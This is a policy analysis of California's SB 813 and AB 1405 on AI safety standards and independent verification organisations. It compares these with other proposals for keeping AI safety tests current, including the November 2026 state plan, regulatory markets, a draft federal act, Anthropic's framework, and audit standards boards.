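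Both tiers were voluntary. According to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, a press release from the legislators who wrote SB 813 and its companion bill, the approach was based on successful standards in other industries, such as the LEED ratings for green buildings. A developer could have ignored the standards without breaking the law. However, if someone sued over harm from a model, a court could have treated an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. In the virology example, the commission could have published a study of novices as an advanced standard, and a developer that preferred the 300 questions could have kept using them.

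After amendments agreed in July, the governor would have appointed four of the seven members: one from a business with more than 100 workers that develops or uses AI, one from a smaller business, an accountant, and an academic who had researched AI safety. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen someone from civil society, and the Senate Rules Committee a representative of workers. The last seat would have belonged to the Attorney General. Encode, an advocacy group, had asked for shared appointments so that no branch of government would have too much influence, but the governor would still have appointed a majority. Only the academic would have needed experience of AI safety research, so the members would have relied heavily on others to judge, for example, whether testers had drawn out a model's full ability.

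The bill originally required the commission to review its standards at least once a year. The July amendments changed this to "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing standards as their number grew. That concern was reasonable for a body covering every use of AI, but the change removed the only deadline. The bill could have kept a yearly review for the most advanced models and allowed longer for everything else. Courts can enforce a fixed deadline, as the EPA has found, but they would struggle to decide whether a commission was reviewing its standards "regularly".

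Under the bill, the commission would not be created if another bill established an e-Safety Advisory Commission. That body would take over the work instead, to avoid having two commissions. AI standards would then have gone to a group that the legislature had designed for a different purpose.

A proposed ballot initiative would create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate advanced AI companies, according to a January analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). This goes much further than SB 813, whose commission could only publish standards, with no guarantee that companies, courts or later laws would use them.

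### Can seven people cover every industry?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. It argued mainly that AI is used in health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and many other fields, and that no seven people could judge tests and audit methods in all of them. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists on separate committees over many years.

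The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the commission could draw on more staff from the state agency that housed it, or that working groups could develop each standard and recommend it to the full commission.

This seems a good answer, because expert panels rarely do all the work themselves. The 16 volunteers of the Preventive Services Task Force cover a wide range of medicine because outside researchers review the evidence for them. The bill's wide scope also caused part of the problem, since a commission concerned only with the most serious dangers of the most advanced models would have needed far fewer kinds of expertise. The organisations that the Chamber prefers can also be very slow. For example, the EU's standards bodies missed their deadline for high-risk AI.

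The Chamber also complained that the bill didn't explain how the commission would adopt a standard. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires public notice and comment and allows court review, but the bill didn't specify whether these applied. The bill also left unclear whether the standards were advice, unofficial benchmarks or something companies would need to meet under other laws. The committee agreed that the bill's author might want to tie the adoption of standards to that Act.

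This complaint is harder to answer, because a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice. If courts accept audits as evidence, an insurer might refuse to cover a developer that hasn't been audited. Companies would then want the same chance to object that they have with a binding rule. The bill could have given them that chance without slowing every update, by requiring the full procedure only for the method of choosing tests.

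TechNet, another trade association, feared that developers would face several incompatible sets of best practices, because Ohio was considering its own proposal for IVOs and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. Its concern about duplicated work is reasonable. A model that helps someone make a virus is equally dangerous in Ohio and California, so the two states have little reason to measure that danger differently.

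The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups argued in an earlier letter against the companion bill, AB 1405, that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and a framework for auditors' conduct. They later opposed a body meant to provide both. These positions would be consistent if the groups wanted national or international organisations to set the standards, but California would then have had to wait for those organisations.

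The Alliance for Secure AI supported SB 813 with the usual argument for delegation, that a standing commission would keep the standards current while independent auditors applied them. The legislature accepted the auditors but dropped the commission, although the Alliance's argument depended on both.

### The act without a commission

The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its final text gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, which must decide how an organisation applies to become an IVO, what qualifies it, and when it should lose that status. The agency must review these requirements "regularly" and revise them as technology, state law and best practice change.

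An organisation that wants to become an IVO must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, as the agency doesn't write the tests itself. Once designated, it must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods and any changes to its application. So an IVO could apply with the 300 virology questions and later replace them with a study of novices. This could be very quick, because no public body would have to vote on the change. But a second IVO could keep using the questions, since the act doesn't require the two to agree.

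The agency has some influence over the choice. One possible ground for suspending an IVO is failing to follow "appropriate standards", which could include failing to replace a worn-out test. But the agency would first need to know that the test was worn out, and the act gives it no permanent panel to assess this.

Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups advise on standards and criteria, and the agency reports their findings to the legislature. Rival engineers may be quick to point out a test that favors a competitor's model, but they share an interest in tests that are easy for everyone. The act sets no terms of office, voting rule or schedule for the groups, so they could meet every month or dissolve once they finish their work.

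The act doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one can pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO therefore can't receive a bonus for a favourable report, but it may still hope to be hired again. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

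AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must first register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the main conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a job where a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their judgement. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, which would help a panel find out which tests had missed a danger.

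CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the two laws as meant to keep AI companies from being the only evaluators of their own technology. The laws make it easier to find a qualified assessor, but a developer can still choose to evaluate its technology alone.

Nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed them up. The order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months before the statutory deadline. It sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for further duties, apparently the registry of auditors. It also asks for advice by mid-November on whether to place IVOs permanently inside the largest developers and have them verify the developers' safety documents.

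Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, still supported expert committees. At an event for United Nations officials that September, he called on nations and leading AI companies to create standards committees, partly to help evaluators do their jobs properly.

### The November 2026 plan

The Government Operations Agency gave the advice Newsom had ordered in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report proposes making much of the voluntary system compulsory. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its central proposal is that the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

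Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures. They would have sufficient access to the models, assess them continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill.

This design makes updating easier because a test can change while the standard stays the same. For example, the state might require a developer to show that its model gives novices no substantial help in making a virus. An IVO could then drop the 300 questions on the day they stopped working. But if the standard doesn't define "substantial", a private IVO also sets the pass mark. The state could prevent this by setting the limit in the standard.

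The plan also links some updates to emergencies. The state could order a developer to shut down a model given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This is a sensible way to learn from a disaster or a near miss, but it wouldn't reveal that a test had become saturated, because a saturated test could mislead regulators for years without causing a shutdown.

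Incident reports could provide earlier warnings. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If a model that had passed its tests did something dangerous, regulators would learn of it sooner and could ask the IVO why its tests had missed the danger.

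The plan leaves partly open who would pay IVOs. It recommends that the state consider assigning IVOs to developers. It would also add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but this would fund CalCompute, a public computing project, rather than the IVOs. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays IVOs and who selects them. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements chosen by the governor's office, so it doesn't show how critics reacted.

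Newsom presented the plan in Washington as a template for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The plan has no legal force, even in California, until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers, starting in January. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI, wants a special session instead. If a bill introduced in January took as long as SB 53, it would become law in about September 2027, and the state would still have to write the standards.

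### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the November report. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a related idea called regulatory markets. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators licensed by the government would compete to sell their services to companies, and every company would have to buy from one.

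Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would write and enforce detailed rules for its clients. The government would check whether each regulator achieved the required outcomes and revoke the licences of those that didn't. Regulators that found cheaper or better ways to achieve the outcomes would gain business. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would attract the money and technical skill that governments lack, without letting the industry set its own goals.

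The government could compare regulators of self-driving cars within months by counting accidents. But it might see no attack with biological weapons for years, whether a regulator was good or careless, so it would have to judge the regulators by their tests. That requires much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. Regulatory markets therefore don't remove the need for an expert body when the danger is rare, though the body would check the regulators' tests instead of writing the tests itself.

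Companies also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose there are five private regulators, and each one's chance of detecting a particular dangerous ability is drawn uniformly at random between 50% and 90%. If the government assigned a regulator at random, the average chance of detection would be 70%. If the developer could identify the weakest and chose it, the average would fall to about 57%. With *k* regulators and chances between *a* and *b*, the expected lowest chance is *a* + (*b* − *a*)/(*k* + 1), so it falls as more regulators compete.

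The figures are invented, and real developers may care about their reputation or want to find dangers before their customers do. A government could also raise the bottom of the range by revoking the weakest regulator's licence. But before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. The same risk applies to IVOs if developers choose them, so the November report's suggestion that officials might assign them is more important than it looks.

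### Two proposals for federal law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft for public debate, without introducing it in Congress. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 813, the draft would establish CAISI in law and have it license IVOs. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to assess whether they complied with the law and whether their safety frameworks and defences were adequate.

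CAISI would set the IVOs' qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, receive their findings, and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It would also publish periodic summaries of the results. These would be useful evidence for updating tests, because CAISI would notice if every model in the country passed the same test, whereas a single IVO sees only its own clients.

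But CAISI's guidance on evaluating AI systems would be voluntary. The law would require the audit and leave the choice of tests to developers and IVOs. CAISI could change its guidance quickly, because no company could claim that the change had broken a binding rule. An IVO that ignored new guidance might have trouble keeping its licence, so the guidance could gradually become compulsory without anyone formally deciding to make it so.

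The other proposal comes from Anthropic, which published a framework for regulating advanced AI in the same month. Developers would have to start working regularly with at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's adoption. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models and be able to question the company.

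The evaluator would then publish a review assessing whether the risk report contained enough information, its analysis was rigorous and its redactions were justified. The review would also state any disagreement with the report's main conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns freely, which is more freedom than METR had when it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

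Under this framework, the developer still chooses how to investigate a risk, and the evaluator criticises the result. A developer could keep using a bad test if it was willing to accept a bad review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay released alongside the framework. He compared AI models to aircraft, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

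In 2024 Anthropic expected some form of outside testing to become law eventually, but thought nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate. It wanted to build a trial version and learn from it. Anthropic now wants binding rules because the risks have grown, but the right tests are still uncertain. A law could require testing now and have a public body revise the tests as evidence comes in. Under the framework, the government would publish standards for evaluators and perhaps license them, so the body doing that work might need little expansion to revise the tests too.

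Anthropic would have to obey these rules itself and, like any company, has an interest in rules that suit its existing practice. But its proposal is stricter than SB 813 on funding. It suggests government funding or a common pool so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

### Bodies that would write the standards

Two 2024 proposals come closer to a standing expert body because they focus on the people who write standards rather than those who apply them.

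David Manheim and colleagues proposed AI audit standards boards, arguing that publishing more standards could do harm if they contradict one another and nobody maintains them. An auditor could then follow whichever standard was most convenient, and a developer could advertise that it had passed an audit that meant little. A permanent board would develop audit methods and revise them as AI changed, much as standing institutions do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Its audits would cover both how a company develops a system and the finished product.

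Under SB 813, each Californian IVO will choose its own methods, so if ten organisations qualify, the state could have ten ways of measuring the same danger. A standing expert board is meant to solve this problem. It could compare the IVOs' results and set a common method, but standardising too early could do damage, because a flaw in that method would mislead every auditor at once. A good compromise might be to require one shared test for each danger and let every IVO add its own tests, which the board could later adopt as replacements.

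The proposed board resembles the accounting bodies that California's legislators also had in mind when they gave an accountant a seat on the commission. But accountants check records against rules that usually change slowly. An AI audit board would have to keep checking whether the test still measures the danger, which requires knowledge that skill in auditing doesn't provide.

Patricia Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce on evaluation standards for general-purpose AI, housed within the institutions that the AI Act created. It would promote evaluations' internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, and portability (roughly, how easily another organisation can use the same evaluation). The taskforce would update its standards as risks changed, and developers would make commitments to help it work.

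The safety chapter of the Code of Practice now calls for something close to the first three qualities. Portability is arguably the quality a regulator most needs, because if the AI Office can run a developer's test itself, it can check the result and repeat the test on a rival's model. When a test works only inside the developer's own systems, the office has to take the developer's word for much of the result.

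A separate taskforce that only maintained evaluation standards would probably work faster than the EU's scientific panel, which has other duties. It might duplicate some of the panel's work, since the panel already advises on evaluations. The taskforce's output could inform the harmonised standards that the AI Act still lacks for these models.

### The designs side by side

The table compares what would happen under each design when a test no longer works. In the last column, "the body" means the commission, agency, board or taskforce responsible for keeping requirements current.

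| Design | Who sets the test | What triggers revision | How often | What binds developers | Who pays | If the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, July draft | The commission, through standards that auditors apply | Changes in law, technology or best practice | At least yearly, then amended to "regularly" | Nothing directly; audits count as evidence in court | Presumably firms that want an audit | Old standards remain |
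| SB 813 as signed | Each IVO | The IVO's judgement; the agency revises only its criteria for IVOs | "Regularly" for the criteria; IVOs report yearly | Nothing directly; audits count as evidence in court | The assessed firm, usually | IVOs can still change their tests |
| November 2026 report | IVOs, under state standards | The IVO's judgement; a shutdown order, for safety guidance | Continuous assessment by IVOs | State standards and independent testing, if enacted | For the legislature to decide | The old standards remain, but IVOs can change their tests |
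| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | Competition, or failure to achieve the required outcomes | Whenever the regulator chooses | The private regulator's rules | Regulated firms | Weak regulators keep their licences |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers and IVOs, with voluntary guidance from CAISI | New guidance or audit findings | Audits twice a year | The duty to undergo audits | Presumably the developer | Audits continue under old guidance |
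| Anthropic's framework | The developer, with a public review by an evaluator | Criticism in the review | At regular reviews | The duty to work with an evaluator | Preferably government or a common pool | Evaluators can still publish criticism |
| Audit standards boards | The board, for audit methods | Changes in AI | Continuously | Depends on the law that adopts the standards | Depends on the law that creates the board | Auditors use old or conflicting methods |
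| EU taskforce | Developers, under the taskforce's standards | New risks or methods | Continuously | The AI Act's duty to evaluate | Presumably the EU | The "state of the art" duty still applies |

Several of these proposed bodies could replace the virology quiz faster than a legislature could. Under SB 813 as signed, an IVO could do it immediately, because the IVO itself chose the quiz. But the developer could then switch to another IVO that still used the quiz, or stop hiring one. A standards board could prevent the switch, and a law requiring testing could prevent the developer from going without an IVO.

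The November report comes closest to combining the two, with compulsory state standards and assessors that can change their tests. The plan most needs somebody to compare the IVOs' tests. Regulators would receive every IVO's unredacted findings, so they could ask two IVOs to test the same model and investigate if one found a danger that the other missed. If the legislature takes up the plan, it could give this job to a small permanent panel with the power to make both IVOs use the better test.
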